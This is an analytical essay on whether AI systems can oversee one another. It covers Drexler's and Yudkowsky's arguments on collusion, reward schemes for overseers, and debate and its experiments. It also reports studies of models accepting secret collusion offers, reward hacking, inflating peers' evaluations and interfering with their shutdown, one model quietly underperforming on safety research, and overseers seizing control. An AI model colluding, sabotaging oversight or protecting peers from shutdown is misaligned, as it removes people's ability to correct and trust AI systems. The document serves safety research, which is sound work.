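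Drexler answered that rejecting a promising approach would take something like a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof either way. He accepted that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how they could protect the world from stronger ones built a few months later. Drexler would use the weaker systems to plan and build defences in advance, so that most resources would already be out of the stronger systems' reach.

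Disagreement over using rival systems this way is largely about how well they could predict one another. Suppose 20 overseers conspire and one defector is enough to expose them. An overseer that thinks each of the other 19 is independently 95% likely to stay silent would put the chance of getting away with it at only 38%. To reach 90%, it would have to be about 99.4% sure of each one's silence. Copies of the same model might be that sure. Systems from different developers that know little about who else is checking would find it much harder, though nobody can say how much harder it would be for a superintelligence.

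The researcher David Dalrymple finds Drexler's argument convincing, but only for large, carefully arranged groups of systems. If two AIs play an unrestricted game against each other, he agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as they become superintelligent. He also favours giving AIs jobs in which collusion would achieve little. In some search programs, for example, an AI can suggest where to look for a solution while ordinary software checks every result, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't get a wrong answer accepted.

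### Paying overseers to report

Rewarding overseers for reporting violations can make it unprofitable to bribe them. Suppose an agent gains 100 by breaking the rules if nobody reports it, and people pay an overseer 30 for exposing it. With two overseers, the violator can pay each of them slightly more than 30 to stay silent and still keep almost 40. With four, the bribes would total more than 120, which exceeds the gain. In general, bribery fails once the number of overseers multiplied by the reward exceeds the violator's gain.

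People have to reward only the first overseer that reports, while the violator has to bribe all four, because any of them could report first. Competition authorities use a similar rule against price-fixing. In the United States, the first company to confess to taking part in a cartel can escape criminal prosecution. After the Justice Department made this leniency easier to get in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to about one a month.

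Distrust between overseers further raises the bribe needed to keep them silent. Suppose the violator can pay only if nobody reports it, and each overseer thinks that each of the other three is 90% likely to stay silent. A promise of 30 is then worth 30 × 0.9³, or about 22, so the violator has to promise each overseer about 41 for the offer to be worth 30.

Rewards are weaker against a full seizure of control, because the violator stands to gain so much. If it gained 1,000, it would take 34 overseers at the same reward to make buying their silence cost more than the gain. An agent that expected to control everything could also offer its helpers a share of power that no human reward could match, although they might not believe the offer. Rewards work better against the smaller violations that would probably come first, such as making an unauthorised copy or hiding money, because these are worth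 less to the violator.

An overseer can also earn a reward by making up a violation. Suppose people wrongly accept 20% of false reports. A false report then earns 6 on average, so people have to fine overseers at least 7.5 for each rejected report to remove the incentive to lie. But if people recognise only half of the true reports, that fine reduces the average value of an honest report from 15 to 11.25. Four overseers would then accept 45 in total to stay silent, and it would take nine overseers to deter the violator. How well rewards work therefore depends heavily on how well people can tell true reports from false ones.

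### How debate is supposed to help

Two AIs that argue in front of a person might help that person judge something too difficult to check alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the rules:

1. Both AIs see a question, and each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge reads the debate and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
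4. Each AI is trying only to maximise its own chance of winning.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person asking two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The person didn't need to know about passports in advance, because each AI had a reason to mention whatever the other had left out.

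The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an AI does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, since its opponent would expose a lie.

Irving and colleagues also show how much a weak judge could achieve in theory. They replace the person with a simple, fast computer program. On its own, the program can solve only problems that are quick to solve. If one AI gives it answers, it can also handle problems whose answers are quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. If two AIs debate perfectly, it can handle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. (Reasonable here means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.)

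For example, suppose Alice says there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She then has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above, and her two figures must add up to 170. The true figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob picks a half that is wrong, and Alice has to divide it again. After about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice had given the right total, Bob would have had no false figure to attack.

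Debate is zero-sum because one AI's chance of winning rises by as much as the other's falls. Fearon's rivals could find a deal because fighting destroyed something both wanted to keep. Two debaters that care only about winning have nothing to bargain over, so neither gains by hiding the other's lie.

But the rules make only the rewards zero-sum, and a trained model may care about something else. If both debaters want humans to have less control, they share an interest that the scoring doesn't reflect. Yudkowsky granted that at least one of two AIs with exactly opposite goals might have reason to betray the other, but he thinks current training can't specify goals so precisely. Irving and colleagues also recognise that one AI might hack the debate so that both win forever, though they hope the other would win by exposing the attempt. That hope is weakest if the debaters are copies of one model,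 as they were in several recent experiments.

A liar might also win without its opponent's help, by breaking an easy question into so many difficult steps that an honest opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes having one AI break the claim into steps while the other only estimates how likely each step is to be true. The first AI then picks an estimate to challenge, and the debate continues there. The second AI can express doubt without finding the mistake. For example, if it gives each of a hundred independent steps a 99% chance of being true, it gives the whole argument only a 37% chance.

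The original theory also placed no limit on how much computation an honest debater might need. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes games in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computation. Its proofs assume a judge that follows its rules without error, so they don't show how debate works with human judges or language models.

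### What tests of debate have found

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. When it saw six, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters chose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them, which made lying harder than it is in a verbal debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests with 507 people and several language models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one true and one false, about little-known topics in science and technology. For comparison, some judges talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements.

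| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people, while a single adviser didn't. But Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. People who are right 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, are not yet reliable judges of what AIs tell them. If they judged overseers' reports with the same accuracy, accepting 57.6% of true reports and 42.4% of false ones, deterring the violator in the earlier example would take 13 overseers.

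The AI judges knew far more at the start and had less room to improve. Their results were mixed, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges didn't do significantly better.

Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges sided with the debater that exploited a cognitive bias in 121 of 196 cases (62%). When asked afterwards, they identified that debater only 30% of the time. Only two of the eight judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in a story sided with that debater, which is hopeful, but eight cases are far too few to rely on.

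In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied a simpler arrangement, closer to ordinary oversight. One AI solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second AI, acting as a critic and free to agree, said whether the solution was right, and a weaker AI judged the solution. In three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it heard the critic as well as the first AI's defense of its answer than when it heard the defense alone. The other two pairs showed no clear difference.

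The critic reduced the number of wrong answers the judge approved, but only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting them and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This suggests that when AI systems oversee one another, a second opinion from a capable and independent system matters more than a long argument.

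Debate can also change how an AI learns. A model trained with an AI judge's approval as its reward may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the task, a problem called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) compared this ordinary training with training in which a critic attacked each solution. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems with known answers, using a weaker AI as the judge.

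In ordinary training, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and ordinary training. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

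However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early experiments its critiques grew longer, and it soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a real fault. They think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict the players.

Oversight is also less likely to work when the overseer is much weaker than the AI it watches. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often an AI would succeed in overseeing one 400 points stronger on the Elo scale. In chess, a player with that lead should score about ten times as many points as the weaker player. The overseer would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, but only 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% when looking for hidden flaws in code and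 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further when the AI being overseen was stronger still. Even in debate, the overseer would fail about half the time, which is weak protection if one failure can't be undone.

### Shared blind spots

Adding overseers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three overseers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%. If instead all three share half of their misses, those shared misses make up 10% of all faults. Each overseer's other misses fall at random among the remaining faults, which adds about 0.1% that all three miss. In total, all three miss about 10% of faults, more than twelve times as many as when their misses are independent.

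Adding more overseers of the same kind can't bring that figure below 10%. The average may also be too optimistic, because it is calculated as if faults were accidents, but an agent that breaks the rules on purpose doesn't choose its faults at random.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. In one public set of test results, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In another set, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design were more likely to make the same mistakes. More accurate models were also more likely to do so, even when their companies and designs differed.

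*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure, and also that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Drexler's scheme needs overseers that are both capable and different, and these results suggest that the two requirements conflict. A weaker overseer with unusual training may detect problems that the best models all miss, but it will also overlook many that they would detect.

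A standard formula gives a rough idea of what a panel is worth. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However many judges one adds, this can't rise above 1/ρ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) give measurements for two panels of language models:

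| Panel | Average correlation | Worth in independent judges | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Nine judges (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger correlations among the most accurate models, including models from different companies.

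Having several models vote adds little accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In that study, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

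Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. This favours Drexler's design over a vote, because his design lets a single dissenter raise the alarm. But somebody has to investigate every alarm, and on many questions the dissenter will be wrong.

Overseers may also do better if they report before they talk to each other. Carro and colleagues let panels of AI judges discuss their answers. In panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

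Most of these figures come from quizzes and grading tasks, so they don't measure how often overseers would miss the same misconduct. Developers could measure that more directly by planting known faults. If three overseers each missed 20% of 200 planted faults independently, all three would be expected to miss only one or two of the same faults. If half of each overseer's misses were shared by all three, they would all miss about 20. The test is useful only to the extent that the planted faults resemble real ones, and developers may share some of their overseers' blind spots.

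### How often models accept offers to collude

Overseers that see a fault may still choose to ignore it. In May 2026, Zeng and Rudzicz reported how often models accept an offer to collude, in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. Four agents competed in a bluffing card game or in a version of Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. An agent could accept a private channel to one partner, or advice that only the two of them would see. The offer described both options as unfair to the other agents. The partner also had to agree, and neither agent faced a penalty for refusing.

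Ten of 12 models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. The exceptions, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But both often accepted when the offer described the same private access without calling it unfair. Four newer models showed a similar pattern:

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Advice, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Advice, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
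| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A conspirator would have no reason to describe its offer as unfair, so the columns with neutral wording are probably the better guide to behaviour outside a test. When the wording of the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance fell to between 0% and 16% among the larger of the original 12 models.

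The game's setup explains some of the acceptance. The prompt told agents to maximise their points, and the offer appeared to come from the game's designer, which may have made it look like part of the rules. Without the instruction to maximise, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, its acceptance of the channel fell to 52%. Also, an agent that cheats other players in a game, as these did, may not be willing to conspire against the people it works for.

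A single model that refused could block many alliances. GPT-4.1 always accepted the secret advice but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance, compared with 5% for DeepSeek-R1. This somewhat supports Drexler's view that diversity disrupts collusion. But a model seeking to collude could learn to invite a different model, and it needed only one partner in this game.

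Zeng and Rudzicz also studied how four small models behaved after forming an alliance. In the card game, players keep each other honest by challenging suspected bluffs. Agents with a secret channel challenged only 31% of the time, compared with 98% before, and their average score roughly tripled. The alliance weakened the check that players were supposed to provide on each other, and mutual oversight between AI systems could fail in the same way.

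### Models that protect other models

An overseer may also be lenient without receiving anything in return. In 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues found that language models sometimes acted against their instructions to save another AI agent from being shut down. Some inflated the other agent's evaluation, and others interfered with the shutdown or the storage of its files. They did this more often when records described the other agent as a good past partner.

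*Peer Preservation in LLMs* independently repeated the main tests on five models, each from a different company, with 50 runs per condition. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

In another version of the replication, a poor evaluation would get a human employee fired instead of an AI agent shut down. The four models tested this way were about as protective of the human as of the AI agent, so the behaviour doesn't look like loyalty to other AIs. It may be closer to the leniency people show when grading a colleague, though neither study established the cause.

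Leniency makes overseers easier to bribe. Suppose an overseer gets 30 for reporting a violation but values sparing a familiar colleague at 20, so it gains only 10 by reporting. A violator that gains 100 could then give four such overseers 40 in total to stay silent and keep 60. Drexler's systems without memory should be less affected, since agents were most protective of those they had worked well with. Developers could also rotate overseers so that none of them checks the same agent for long.

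Training alone may not stop models from protecting their peers. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* tested one small model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three training stages. The combined rate of four kinds of protective misconduct was 16.3%, then 17.5%, then 15.1%, although the mix of behaviours changed. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models tended to be less protective, but not at every step up in size.

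Safety work can also suffer in other ways. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### Who watches the overseers

Overseers can become dangerous themselves. An AI that is allowed to shut down any agent it accuses can use that power against all its rivals, and one that inspects everybody's work learns everybody's weaknesses. Both raise its chance of seizing control successfully. In the coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues, overseers that together held more than half of all the strength could expel everyone else, including the people who had appointed them.

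Under Drexler's proposal, AI overseers report their findings to people but don't act on them, and people choose the plans. An overseer that can only report has less to gain by lying if people check its reports before acting on them. If they check one report in 20, an overseer that files five false reports against a rival has a 77% chance that none of the five is checked. That chance falls to 13% if they check one in three.

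Yudkowsky has a more basic objection to building AIs that spy on one another. Such systems have to reason about other minds and about deception, the abilities he least wants an untrusted AI to practise. He would feel less unsafe with a single AI that worked on one engineering problem and set off an alarm if it began to think about minds. That restriction rules out an AI overseer, so his alternative gives up the protection of a second system and depends on the alarm never failing.

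Courts could help settle disputes over an overseer's report. If an overseer reports a fault in an AI that a company depends on, the company has a reason to deny it, and a developer that runs its own overseers has a reason to prefer ones that find few faults. A court can hear independent experts and order both the company and the developer to hand over records and pay for damage. It could also enforce an overseer's reward if AIs had the legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, though every reward would add to the overseer's resources.

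But lawsuits take months, and an agent might do its damage in minutes, so somebody needs the power to stop an agent before the arguments are heard. One way to limit that power would be to let an overseer pause an agent for only an hour unless a person extends the pause. Twenty-four dishonest overseers could still keep a rival paused all day by taking turns, so each should get only a few pauses and lose them if people find its reasons false.

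All these safeguards need people who can still tell good reasons from bad ones, and in the tests of debate people often couldn't. But some human authority doesn't depend on winning an argument with an AI. People who control a data centre's electricity supply can switch it off without understanding what the systems inside are doing, as long as they haven't handed that control to the AI overseers.
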